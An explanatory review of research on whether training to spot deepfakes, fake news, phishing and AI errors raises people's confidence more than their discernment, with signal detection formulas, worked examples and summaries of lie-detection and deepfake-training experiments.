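# When training raises confidence more than the ability to detect fakes and errors

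## Confidence, discernment and how each is measured

Employers, schools and governments train people to recognise deepfakes (images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or altered), false news stories, phishing emails that trick staff into giving away passwords, and wrong answers from AI assistants. This training can change people's discernment, meaning their ability to tell genuine items from false ones, counting both the false items they accept and the genuine ones they reject. It can also change their confidence, meaning their belief that their own judgments are right. Training may raise one, both or neither. The difference is important for overseers, the people who check an AI system's output and step in when it is wrong, because an overseer who has become more confident without becoming more discerning may check less and miss more.

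A questionnaire at the end of a course usually measures only the change in confidence. *Impact of a Blended-Learning Rapid Sequence Intubation Training Program* is a typical example, covering 45 emergency physicians who took a course on sedating and paralysing a patient to place a breathing tube. The share reporting high confidence rose from 22.2% before the course to 93.4% after it, with the physicians rating their earlier confidence in retrospect. These percentages don't show whether the physicians became better at intubating patients.

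*Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) pooled studies from education and workplace training and found that learners' ratings of their own knowledge were most closely related to their motivation and satisfaction, and only moderately related to measured learning. The link with motivation and satisfaction remained stronger even where learners had practised rating themselves and received feedback on their ratings. Nearly a third of the evaluation studies nonetheless treated self-rated knowledge as evidence of learning. By contrast, *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair*, a review of surgical training, places 14 publications at its lowest level of evidence because they report only learners' reactions and self-ratings, and does not count them as showing competence.

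### Hits, false alarms and d′

A test of discernment contains false items and genuine ones, and the person flags whatever they judge to be fake or wrong. Two proportions describe the result:

- hit rate, H = false items flagged ÷ all false items
- false alarm rate, F = genuine items flagged ÷ all genuine items

Someone who flags everything has a perfect hit rate, so H alone is no evidence of skill. Signal detection theory separates skill from readiness to flag. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the model. Each item seems fake to some degree. False items seem more fake on average than genuine ones, but the two ranges overlap. The person sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags every item above it. Lowering the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms. To get more hits and fewer false alarms, the person has to reduce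 the overlap by learning something about what distinguishes false items from genuine ones.

The theory supplies one number for sensitivity and one for the criterion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(50%) is 0. Likewise, z(70%) is 0.52, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(5%) is −1.64. The Excel command for z is NORMSINV. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so moving from 50% to 60% raises z by 0.25, while moving from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.10.

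d′ is the distance between the average false item and the average genuine one, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell them apart. A c of 0 means the person leans neither way, and a negative c means they lean toward flagging items as false. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, use the same convention for AI-generated images. Other researchers reverse it, including Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. They treat truth as the thing to detect, so their "conservative" reader is one who calls more stories fake.

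In an invented example, an analyst takes a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine items, goes on a course, and then takes a comparable test.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged (H) | 70% | 80% |
| Genuine items flagged (F) | 30% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 69% |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| c | 0 | −0.32 |

When the two kinds of item are equal in number, accuracy is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, a formula that teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give alongside the one for d′. Her d′ is 0.524 + 0.524 = 1.05 before the course and 0.842 + 0.202 = 1.04 afterwards. Her discernment is almost unchanged, but she flags items more readily, so she would score ten points higher on a test made only of fakes.

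Accuracy has a weakness too, because it depends on the proportion of fakes. Suppose the analyst returns to work and meets 1,000 items, of which 50 are fake. At her old rates she would catch 35 fakes and wrongly flag 285 genuine items. At her new rates she catches 40 and wrongly flags 399. She catches five more fakes but raises 114 more false alarms, and her accuracy falls from 70% to 59%. That might be worthwhile if missing a fake is disastrous, but her employer could have got the same result without the training by asking her to flag more freely.

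Confusing a change in sensitivity with a change in criterion leads people to the wrong remedy. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items later in a shift. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion rather than tired eyes, and that remedies for a changed criterion would fail if sensitivity were the problem. Radiologists were once disturbed that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, until it emerged that part of the disagreement came from different criteria.

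The measures also have limits. d′ is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from false and genuine items both follow bell curves of equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful. Checking it requires graded answers rather than yes-or-no ones. Researchers treat each point on the rating scale as a possible cut-off, plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each point, and take the area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discernment. A more practical problem is that a rate of exactly 0% or 100% has an infinite z. One remedy is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of false and genuine items, so 20 fakes caught out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

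A change in c describes a shift in the pattern of answers, which can have more than one psychological cause. People may have decided to be stricter, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham caution that the same change appears if the training makes every item look more suspicious while the cut-off stays where it was.

### Three ways of asking about confidence

Researchers can ask for confidence after each item, as an estimate of the total score, or as a general belief about ability.

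After each item, the person rates how sure they are of that answer, in percent or on a scale from "guessing" to "certain". This method takes the most work, and it is the only one of the three that shows which answers a person doubts.

To get an estimated total, researchers ask people at the end of a test how many questions they got right. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 59 people gave this estimate after a ten-question general knowledge quiz and again after three reasoning problems. On average, they guessed 5.92 right on the quiz and got 6.64. On the reasoning problems, they guessed 2.41 and got 1.86. They were underconfident on the quiz and overconfident on the reasoning problems, although they did about equally well on both. An overconfidence score from one kind of material is therefore a poor guide to overconfidence on another.

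Self-efficacy is a person's general belief that they can do a task. In *Evaluating a global classroom initiative to teach machine learning applications in healthcare*, 17 learners rated their confidence in each of a list of capabilities from 0 ("cannot do at all") to 100 ("highly certain can do"), before and after a course. The ratings rose for every capability. Such a rating isn't about a particular answer, so nobody can mark it right or wrong.

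General self-ratings of AI literacy hardly track performance. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that gave people both a self-rating scale and a scored test, and found a correlation of .055 (95% interval −.047 to .156). All three studies came from one research programme, so the figure is tentative, but *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found low correlations using different instruments. It asked 288 teachers in Taiwan to rate statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices" and to answer scenario questions, including one about which classroom task suits a chatbot setting that makes output more varied. Some groups of teachers overrated themselves, some underrated themselves, and some were about right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats belief about one's skill as a different construct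 from the skill, and notes that only 3 of the 16 AI-literacy scales in a systematic review tested performance.

*Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (Double, 2025) tested whether people can report how well they judge their own performance. Its 179 participants answered a questionnaire with statements such as "I know when I am performing well". Some weeks earlier, they had judged which of two boxes held more dots, rating their confidence each time, and had solved abstract pattern puzzles. Those who described themselves as good self-monitors had been more confident on the dots (a correlation of .30) and slightly worse at both tasks (−.15 and −.23). Their confidence did not track accuracy better on any of the measures, and on several it tracked accuracy worse. These correlations are small, and the questionnaire asked about tasks in general while the confidence ratings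 concerned two particular ones. Still, the study gives no sign that a questionnaire can replace ratings given item by item.

### Calibration and resolution

Confidence ratings given after each item can be assessed for calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, so answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Resolution is how much higher confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. The table below shows invented data for three people who judge the same ten items and get the same seven right.

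| Answer | Result | Ana's confidence | Ben's confidence | Chloe's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 50% | 60% |
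| 10 | wrong | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| **Average** | 70% right | 70% | 70% | 88% |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, because her confidence matches how often she is right, but she has no resolution, because her confidence doesn't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. Ben is also calibrated, since he is right on all the answers he rates at 100% and half of those he rates at 50%, but his confidence is 29 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If they had only estimated their total scores, Ana and Ben would have looked identical. Chloe is overconfident by 18 points, yet her ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Her three least confident answers are her three mistakes, so a supervisor with time to recheck three answers should want her ratings. Ana's and Chloe's patterns follow examples in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali,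 Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give formulas for both. Suppose a person gives N answers, Nⱼ of them at confidence level fⱼ. Let pⱼ be the share right at that level and p the share right overall. Then:

calibration index = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ (fⱼ − pⱼ)²

resolution index = (1/N) Σ Nⱼ (pⱼ − p)²

A lower calibration index is better, as is a higher resolution index. Ana scores 0 on both, Ben scores 0 on calibration and 0.06 on resolution, and Chloe scores 0.108 on calibration and 0.21 on resolution. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, combines the two indexes. It equals p(1 − p) plus the calibration index minus the resolution index, and lower is better. Ana's is 0.21, Ben's 0.15 and Chloe's 0.108, so by this measure Chloe's resolution more than offsets her overconfidence.

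Real people show the same split. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* tested anaesthesiology residents on 13 items. They answered 80.9% correctly but were confident in only 64.2% of their answers, so as a group they were under-confident. Their resolution was good, with confident answers right 90.8% of the time and the others 63.3%. Even so, half of the residents gave at least one wrong answer with confidence.

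Resolution depends on skill at the task, which matters for training studies. Someone who is guessing gets some items right by luck and can't know which ones. If a course raises d′, resolution should rise too, even without any gain in self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend meta-d′, which is the d′ that an ideal judge of their own answers would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives a measure of efficiency, where 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decisions is lost by the time the person rates their confidence. The correction is imperfect, and Pournaghdali and colleagues cite evidence that a general tendency towards high or low ratings still affects it. That tendency is worth reporting separately. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* measures it as average confidence and likens it to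 c, because people can choose to use the top of the scale just as they can choose to flag more items.

### What training can do to both

Crossing the two changes gives nine possible results.

| | Discernment up | Discernment flat | Discernment down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence up** | Better and surer | Surer only | Surer and worse |
| **Confidence flat** | Better without feeling it | No change in either | Worse without feeling it |
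| **Confidence down** | Better and more doubtful | More doubtful only | Worse and less sure |

Published studies of deepfakes, false news, phishing and AI advice fall into several of these cells. A questionnaire about confidence can identify a study's row but not its column. The hypothetical analyst belongs in the middle column regardless of her confidence. Her behaviour at work changed a great deal, but the grid doesn't show this, so c needs to be reported alongside it.

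"Surer only" is the bad cell for anyone who starts out well calibrated or overconfident. But the anaesthesiology residents' average confidence was well below their accuracy, so a course that only reassured them would have improved their calibration, at least until their confidence overshot their accuracy. It would also have made them more confident in some of their wrong answers. Whether extra confidence does harm depends on where people started, which is a reason to measure confidence before the course as well as after.

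The size of each change matters as much as its direction. *Primary care online training on multifactorial breast cancer risk* belongs in the "better and surer" cell for knowledge, because its 35 participants, as a group, improved on a knowledge test and rated their knowledge and confidence higher. But the test score rose by only 0.77 on a ten-point scale, while self-rated knowledge rose by about a third of its whole range, and 26% of participants did worse on the test after the training. The scales are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some of those 26% may have left feeling that they knew more.

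To show that training raised only confidence, a study has to measure both confidence and discernment, ideally on the same items. It needs genuine items as well as false ones, because otherwise the false alarm rate, and therefore d′, can't be calculated. It also needs a comparison group that takes the same tests without the training, because people may improve or become more confident just from taking a test twice. That group should rate its confidence too, since Double cites studies in which simply asking for ratings changed how people performed.

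Kamali and colleagues partly made up for the lack of a comparison group by varying the order of the image sets. Half of their analysts judged one set before the training and another after it, and the other half judged the same sets in the reverse order. All of them rated their confidence on every image. This design cancels out any difference in difficulty between the sets, but not the effect of practice, because everyone had already judged 40 images before the training began.

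Finally, the study has to be large enough to support the claim that training raised confidence alone. Confidence scales often move a lot, while d′ from a few dozen items is noisy, so a small experiment can easily find a significant rise in confidence and no significant change in d′ even when the training improved discernment. If the interval around the change in d′ runs from a small loss to a substantial gain, the study has shown that confidence rose but has not settled whether discernment changed.

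## Why training can raise confidence without raising ability

A course can make people more confident in their judgments without making them right more often. Experiments on lie detection, driving and study skills suggest several ways this happens, and more than one can occur in the same course.

### More reasons for each judgment

Courses in detection usually teach cues, features that are supposed to distinguish false items from genuine ones. Someone who has learned ten cues can find a reason for almost any verdict. A verdict backed by reasons feels sounder than a hunch, and it can feel that way even when the cues are worthless.

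Kassin and Fong (1999), in *I'm Innocent!*, tested this kind of training on police-style interrogations. Sixteen participants either committed a mock crime (breaking and entering, vandalism, shoplifting or a computer break-in) or did something related but innocent. The experimenters gave them incentives to deny involvement and interrogated them on videotape. Forty observers watched tapes and judged who was lying. According to *On the Psychology of Confessions* (Kassin, 2005), the observers were college students, some of whom were randomly assigned to first take a condensed course in the Reid technique, an influential American method of questioning suspects.

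Overall, the observers did no better than chance. Those who had taken the course were less accurate than those who had not, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgments. They also leaned towards guilty judgments, which in signal detection terms means a lower criterion (c).

The technique's manual treats averted eyes, slouching and a frozen posture as signs of deception, and it lists both "anxious" and "unconcerned" as suspicious attitudes. An observer using this list can find grounds to suspect nearly anybody. Kassin describes two cases in which opposite signs led detectives to the same conclusion. Florida investigators suspected Tom Sawyer of murder because his face flushed in an interview, but he had a social anxiety disorder that made him blush and sweat. Detectives in another case apparently suspected 14-year-old Michael Crowe of killing his sister because he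 showed too little emotion at her death. Both confessed under interrogation, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Kassin and Fong's experiment is small, so its effect on accuracy is uncertain. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, a meta-analysis of lie-detection training by Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), puts the experiment's loss of accuracy at 0.67 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.30. The course may have lowered accuracy a lot or hardly at all. It also raised both confidence and the number of reasons people gave, so the experiment can't show that the reasons caused the confidence. And if the mock suspects gave off few valid cues, no course could have made the observers accurate. The tapes are therefore a reasonable way to test whether people gain confidence from unhelpful cues, but not how well the Reid technique works on real suspects.

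Results from students who took a short course might also not apply to professionals. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed the tapes to 44 police investigators from Florida and Ontario and compared them with 20 trained and 20 untrained students. Each investigator judged eight suspects, four of them guilty, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 10. The investigators were no better than the students at telling liars from truth-tellers, but they were more confident. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) found that police were also more confident than students when separating true confessions from false ones, but less accurate.

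Among the 44 investigators, years of experience and special training both correlated with a stronger tendency to judge suspects deceptive, but neither correlated with accuracy. This is weaker evidence than Kassin and Fong's because experience and training were not randomly assigned. Suspicious people may be more likely to join the police or to sign up for courses on spotting liars.

Most lie-detection training has had better results than Kassin and Fong's, which were the most negative of the 30 controlled studies that Hauch and colleagues pooled. Across 3,614 participants, training improved accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, enough to put the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. Results varied widely. Blair's 2009 study, which also taught the Reid technique but tested it on interviews from actual theft cases, found a gain of 1.26 standard deviations.

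Courses on what people say, such as how detailed and logically consistent a story is, improved accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for courses on body language and tone of voice. Hauch and colleagues attribute the difference to validity, since liars and truth-tellers differ more in the content of their stories than in how they move. This fits the idea that people learn something from training on valid cues but only gain confidence from training on invalid ones. However, the meta-analysis covers accuracy and not confidence, so it doesn't support the claim about confidence.

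The improvement was also uneven. Only 11 of the 30 studies reported results for lies and truths separately. In those, training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and the recognition of truthful statements by 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. If training had only made people readier to call statements lies, they would have done worse on the truthful ones, so on average they probably did learn something, though they probably also became readier to call statements lies. Hauch and colleagues describe two experiments in which Masip and colleagues deliberately taught useless cues. People who learned useless signs of lying called more statements lies, people who learned useless signs of honesty called more statements true, and an untrained group did not shift. Training can therefore change people's answers without teaching them anything useful, much as someone who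 has learned the signs of a deepfake may start seeing them in real faces.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examined whether people detect lies badly because they rely on the wrong cues or because liars give few valid ones away. It concluded that the shortage of valid cues is the bigger problem. Training therefore has little to teach, but students can still come away with a long list of cues.

### Practice that feels like mastery

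When training teaches a physical or mental skill through repetition, getting through the exercise is usually the best evidence learners have of their ability. But that evidence is poor if the exercise is easier or more predictable than the real task.

Gregersen (1996), in *Young drivers' overestimation of their own skill*, compared two ways of teaching learner drivers to brake and swerve in an emergency, using a car fitted with equipment to simulate a slippery road. The "skill" group practised to become as good as possible at the manoeuvre. The "insight" group used the same kind of situation to discover that their ability to perform it might be limited and unpredictable. In a later test the two groups performed about equally well, but the skill group rated their own ability higher and overestimated it more.

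Gregersen's comparison had no untrained group, so it can't show which course changed people's confidence. The skill training may have raised it, or the insight training may have lowered it while the skill group stayed as overconfident as before. The experiment does show that two courses with the same effect on performance can leave people with different levels of confidence.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving in Rain, Sleet, or Snow?*, Horrey and colleagues say that earlier training in skills such as skid control led to worse safety outcomes. They suggest that drivers may have become overconfident and then forgotten what they had learned, and they favour insight training as a remedy. *Optimism Bias*, a review of ways to reduce drivers' overconfidence, calls the evidence "limited and conflicting" but finds the insight-based approach the most promising.

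The same review also reports that drivers rate their skill and safety lower when they are told that someone will test their driving afterwards. So people might take back some of the confidence they express in an ordinary questionnaire if anything depended on it.

Courses on spotting fakes can give students the same experience as the skill group by ending with obvious examples. Nearly everyone gets these right, and students don't learn how well they would do on a convincing fake.

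### Remembering a worse past

People can also feel that they have improved because they remember starting lower than they did. Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, asked students to rate their study skills, then randomly assigned them to a study-skills course or a waiting list. After the course, the researchers asked both groups to recall their original ratings. Students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had, while the waiting-list group showed no such bias.

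The course-takers also reported more improvement and expected better exam grades, but the course had no effect on their grades. Months later, they remembered their results for that term as better than they had been.

Conway and Ross start from the idea that people expect courses to work. Someone who gives up time for a course, and whose skills seem about the same afterwards, can keep believing that it worked by deciding that they used to be worse. People who answer questions with an AI system's help can make a related mistake by taking credit for its contribution.

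In some courses, people probably revise their earlier self-ratings because they have learned what good study skills look like and correctly see the old ratings as naive. This explanation doesn't fit Conway and Ross's results well. They asked students to recall the rating they had given, not to give a new one, and the grades show no sign that the students had become better at studying.

This is a serious problem for any evaluation that collects its "before" ratings after the training. The evaluation of the intubation course did this, so part of the emergency physicians' rise in confidence may have come from remembering their initial confidence as lower than it was. Collecting the ratings before the course avoids that problem, but it doesn't address the other part of Conway and Ross's finding, that students were also too optimistic about their exams.

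### Errors that nobody reports back

In many detection jobs, people see only some of the results of their judgments, so those who judge badly may not lose confidence. People often discover a missed fake because it does damage. But when someone quarantines a genuine email or rejects a correct AI answer, usually nobody learns of the mistake.

The invented analyst with 1,000 items to check made 300 errors before the course and 409 after it, counting both missed fakes and false alarms. If she hears only about missed fakes, she sees her errors fall from 15 to 10 and wrongly concludes that the course cut them by a third.

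The feedback investigators get from interrogations can be false as well as incomplete. Kassin has asked many police investigators whether their methods might make innocent people confess, and the most common answer was "No, because I do not interrogate innocent people." An investigator who believes this will treat a confession as proof that the initial judgment was right, even if the suspect confessed only because of the pressure.

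*Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (2006) reports that the psychologist Paul Ekman listed inadequate feedback from errors among the reasons people fail to catch lies. But experiments that supplied feedback have had modest results. Hauch and colleagues pooled four studies that told people whether their judgments were right and found that accuracy rose by 0.19 standard deviations. Without one unusually favourable study, the gain fell to 0.06, which is compatible with no effect. Three studies that combined feedback with lessons about cues did better, with gains between 0.49 and 1.50. Hauch and colleagues point out that people who learn that an answer was wrong still don't know which cue misled them.

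These studies measured accuracy, but the explanation here is about confidence. Feedback could reduce overconfidence by showing people that they are often wrong, even if it didn't make them more accurate. It therefore remains plausible that a lack of feedback lets overconfidence persist, but the evidence for this is less direct than the evidence for the effects of cues or revised memories.

### A model in which only confidence grows

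A simple model shows how confidence can rise while discernment stays the same. Suppose each item gives a person an impression, which we represent as a number. They answer "fake" if the number is above zero and "genuine" if it is below. They feel surer the further the number is from zero, and they say they are sure if it is above 1 or below -1.

For fakes, these numbers follow a bell curve with mean m = 0.25 and spread (standard deviation) s = 1. For genuine items, the mean is −0.25 and the spread is the same. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, which makes Φ the reverse of the function z. Then:

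accuracy = Φ(m/s)

share of answers that are sure and right = 1 − Φ((1 − m)/s)

share of answers that are sure and wrong = Φ((−1 − m)/s)

Accuracy is Φ(0.25), or 60%. The person is sure and right on 22.7% of answers and sure and wrong on 10.6%, so they feel sure on about 33% of answers.

Suppose a course multiplies both the means and the spread by 1.5. This could happen if the new cues mostly restate an impression the person already had. Someone who found a face slightly odd now notices odd skin and odd lighting, and counts one impression twice. The ratio m/s is still 0.25, so accuracy is still 60%. But many more impressions now fall beyond the fixed threshold of 1, so the share of sure answers rises to 52%.

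By comparison, a course that adds a worthless cue increases the spread without moving the means, because the cue varies at random. A course that teaches something real moves the means apart and leaves the spread unchanged.

| | Before | Evidence scaled up | Worthless cue added | Something learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | ±0.25 | ±0.375 | ±0.25 | ±0.375 |
| Spread | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| d′ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
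| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 57% | 65% |
| Sure answers | 33% | 52% | 51% | 35% |
| Accuracy when sure | 68% | 65% | 60% | 76% |
| Sure and wrong, as a share of all answers | 11% | 18% | 20% | 8% |

With the worthless cue, people become less accurate and more confident, as in Kassin and Fong's result. More surprisingly, real learning raises accuracy by five points but the share of sure answers by only two. In this model, the only course worth paying for produces the smallest rise in confidence, so a manager who chose by questionnaire would pick one of the other two.

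This effect depends on the threshold for "sure" staying at 1. If people raised it to 1.5 when their evidence scaled up, their confidence would return to its earlier level. But to know they should raise it, they would have to notice that their sure answers were now right 65% of the time instead of 68%. That difference is too small to notice over a hundred answers, even with complete feedback.

The model is only an illustration and leaves out changes of criterion, which Kassin and Fong found. No experiment described above measured anyone's internal evidence. The model shows that confidence can rise a lot without vanity or wishful thinking, simply because people keep interpreting the strength of their impressions as they did before the course.

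### The Dunning–Kruger objection

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they compared with others. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile, ahead of only 12% of the group, but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to do a task well and to recognise when they have done it badly. If so, training that improves those skills should also reduce overconfidence, and in one of their experiments a short lesson in logic helped low scorers see how badly they had done.

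Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear even if weak performers had no less insight into their performance than anyone else. Suppose nobody knows how they did and everyone guesses the 62nd percentile. People in the bottom quarter average about the 12th percentile, so they overrate themselves by 50 points. People in the top quarter average about the 88th, so they underrate themselves by 26. A graph of these results would seem to show that weak performers lack insight, even though everyone in the example is equally ignorant of how they did.

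Luck adds to the effect. A test score reflects both ability and luck, and the bottom quarter of scorers includes a disproportionate number of people who were unlucky on the test. Their self-ratings may fairly describe their usual ability but look inflated next to their low scores.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) found the familiar Dunning–Kruger pattern when they sorted people into quarters by intelligence score, but little sign of it when they used statistical methods less open to these problems. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) used much larger samples and found that low scorers really were somewhat worse at judging whether their answers were right. The Dunning–Kruger effect therefore seems to be partly an artefact.

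The objection applies whenever researchers give a course, test everyone, and report that the weakest trainees overrate themselves the most. It doesn't apply to randomised comparisons of trained and untrained people, such as Kassin and Fong's or Conway and Ross's. The artefact comes from grouping people by a score that is partly luck. Random assignment is unrelated to luck on the test, so good and bad days are equally common in both groups on average. So is any general habit of guessing the 62nd percentile, which cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. If the trained group is no more accurate but is more confident, by more than chance would explain, the training produced the extra confidence.

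Researchers lose this protection if they then examine the trained group's low scorers separately, because they are sorting by luck again. To find out whether weak performers gain the most unwarranted confidence, they should identify them with a test given to both groups before the course and measure overconfidence with a different test.

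## Laboratory experiments on training people to spot deepfakes

In a typical deepfake experiment, people look at faces or short videos, some real and some AI-generated, and say which are which. Some participants take a lesson first. Two experiments published in 2022 and 2023 gave people lists of signs to look for and found no clear benefit. Newer lessons have often worked, though part of the reported improvement comes from people labeling more images as fake, whether the images are real or not.

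### Lists of tell-tale signs

In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) randomly assigned 280 people to four groups. One group looked at 20 labelled fakes. Another read a list of ten tell-tale signs, such as mismatched earrings, with example images. A third read the same list and saw the names of the signs under every test image. The control group ranked greeting messages instead. Everyone then judged whether each of 20 faces was real or fake. The faces were drawn at random from a pool of 50 real photographs and 50 images made by StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a nine-point scale.

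Accuracy was 59.7% in the control group and between 60.5% and 64.3% in the other three, but the differences were not statistically significant. These averages combine accuracy on fake faces with accuracy on real faces, which changed in opposite directions. The table gives the rates for fake and real faces separately, along with the d′ and c calculated from them.

| | Fakes flagged | Real faces flagged | d′ | c | Confidence |
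|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 51.75% | 31.6% | 0.52 | 0.22 | 6.77 |
| Looked at fakes | 62.0% | 40.4% | 0.55 | −0.03 | 6.47 |
| Advice once | 62.3% | 34.2% | 0.72 | 0.05 | 7.18 |
| Advice with reminders | 69.1% | 39.5% | 0.76 | −0.12 | 6.80 |

For the control group, z(51.75%) is 0.04 and z(31.6%) is −0.48, so d′ is 0.04 + 0.48 = 0.52 and c is −½(0.04 − 0.48) = 0.22. For the group with reminders, d′ is 0.76 and c is −0.12. That group caught 17 percentage points more fakes than the control group but also wrongly flagged 8 percentage points more real faces. Looking at fakes without any advice lowered the criterion, c, but barely changed d′.

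The two groups that got advice seem to have gained about 0.2 in d′, but this could be chance. Bray and colleagues calculated d′ for each participant and found no significant difference between the groups, though their F statistic of 2.46 was close to the 2.64 or so needed for significance. Each person had judged only about ten fakes and ten real faces, so the individual scores were noisy. For the group with reminders, the published averages and standard deviations give a rough 95% interval for the change in accuracy from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 9.8. Bray and colleagues reasonably argue that a gain of about 2 points would have little practical value, but their data are compatible with a gain several times larger.

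Differences in confidence between the groups were small but statistically significant, and confidence was highest after one-time advice. The extra confidence was almost entirely in verdicts of "fake". When people in the control group called a face fake, their average confidence was 5.92, compared with 6.99 for people who had read the advice once. For verdicts of "real", the averages were 7.15 and 7.18. The rates in the table imply that, with equal numbers of fakes and real faces, a verdict of "fake" was right about 62% of the time in the control group and 65% after advice. People who had read the advice were therefore noticeably surer of verdicts that were hardly more reliable, as one would expect if a list of cues mainly gives people reasons for suspicion. I would not build much on this single result, because the group with reminders had the same list in front of it throughout, and its average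 confidence matched the control group's.

The ten signs also varied a lot in reliability. People who called a face fake because of mismatched earrings were right about eight times as often as they were wrong. The sign they cited most often was odd accessories, but when they relied on it they were wrong almost as often as they were right. The four most reliable signs appeared in only 27% of the answers from people who had learned them, probably because many faces have no earrings or glasses to check.

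Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, ran a similar test on 454 unpaid volunteers from social media, using 20 ten-second videos. Some first read ten tips from the MIT Media Lab, such as checking whether the skin looks too smooth. Accuracy was about the same with the tips (61%) as without them (60%), and average confidence was 74% in both groups. The sample was large enough to make a gain of more than about four points unlikely, so the study is better evidence against a large benefit than Bray and colleagues' result. One weakness is that some volunteers had posted detection tips in the comments under the recruitment adverts, where people in the control group could read them.

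Somoray and Miller's volunteers knew that exactly half the videos were fake, and they called 51% of them real. Bray and colleagues' participants didn't know the proportion, and their control group flagged only 8.4 faces out of 20. Knowing the proportion may have kept Somoray and Miller's volunteers from becoming more suspicious after the tips. But it doesn't always keep people's answers close to that proportion. People in an earlier experiment had the same information and called 67% of videos real.

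Whether the volunteers were overconfident depended on how they were asked. Their confidence in individual videos averaged 74%, 13 points above their accuracy. But when Somoray and Miller asked how many of the 20 videos they had judged correctly, they guessed about 10 on average, and the true average was about 12. The format of the questions may explain some of this. The slider for each video ran from 50% to 100%, so anyone who left it near the middle was claiming about 75%. For the total, people knew that guessing at random would score about 10.

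### Pictures, games and feedback

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five kinds of lesson on 1,200 Americans, 1,112 of whom remained after exclusions. The first lesson gave written hints about common errors, such as merged fingers, skin that looks too perfect and physically impossible shadows. The second added an example picture to each hint. The third was a timed game in which people clicked on the error. The fourth was practice on ten images, with feedback on each answer but no hints. The fifth was a paragraph on how image generators work. A control group had no lesson. The test contained ten fakes and five real images, and afterwards people rated their confidence once, from 0 to 100.

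| | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | d′ | c | Confidence | Fakes flagged two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 61.3% | 16.0% | 1.28 | 0.35 | 68.0 | 63.5% |
| Written hints | 68.8% | 17.0% | 1.44 | 0.23 | 72.8 | 68.1% |
| Hints with pictures | 74.3% | 20.0% | 1.49 | 0.09 | 72.4 | 68.4% |
| Game | 65.7% | 18.6% | 1.30 | 0.24 | 68.2 | 61.5% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 15.7% | 1.26 | 0.38 | 74.2 | 63.6% |
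| How generators work | 64.5% | 16.0% | 1.37 | 0.31 | 67.8 | 64.0% |

Only the written hints and the hints with pictures significantly increased the share of fakes that people caught. The hints with pictures raised it most, by 13 points. However, the d′ and c columns, calculated from the group averages, suggest that much of this gain came from a lower criterion, meaning a greater readiness to call any image fake. If the control group had kept its d′ of 1.28 but flagged images as readily as the picture group, it would have caught about 71% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 23% of the real images. That accounts for more than nine of the 13 points. The picture group caught somewhat more fakes than this and wrongly flagged somewhat fewer real images, so its members probably also got better at telling the two apart.

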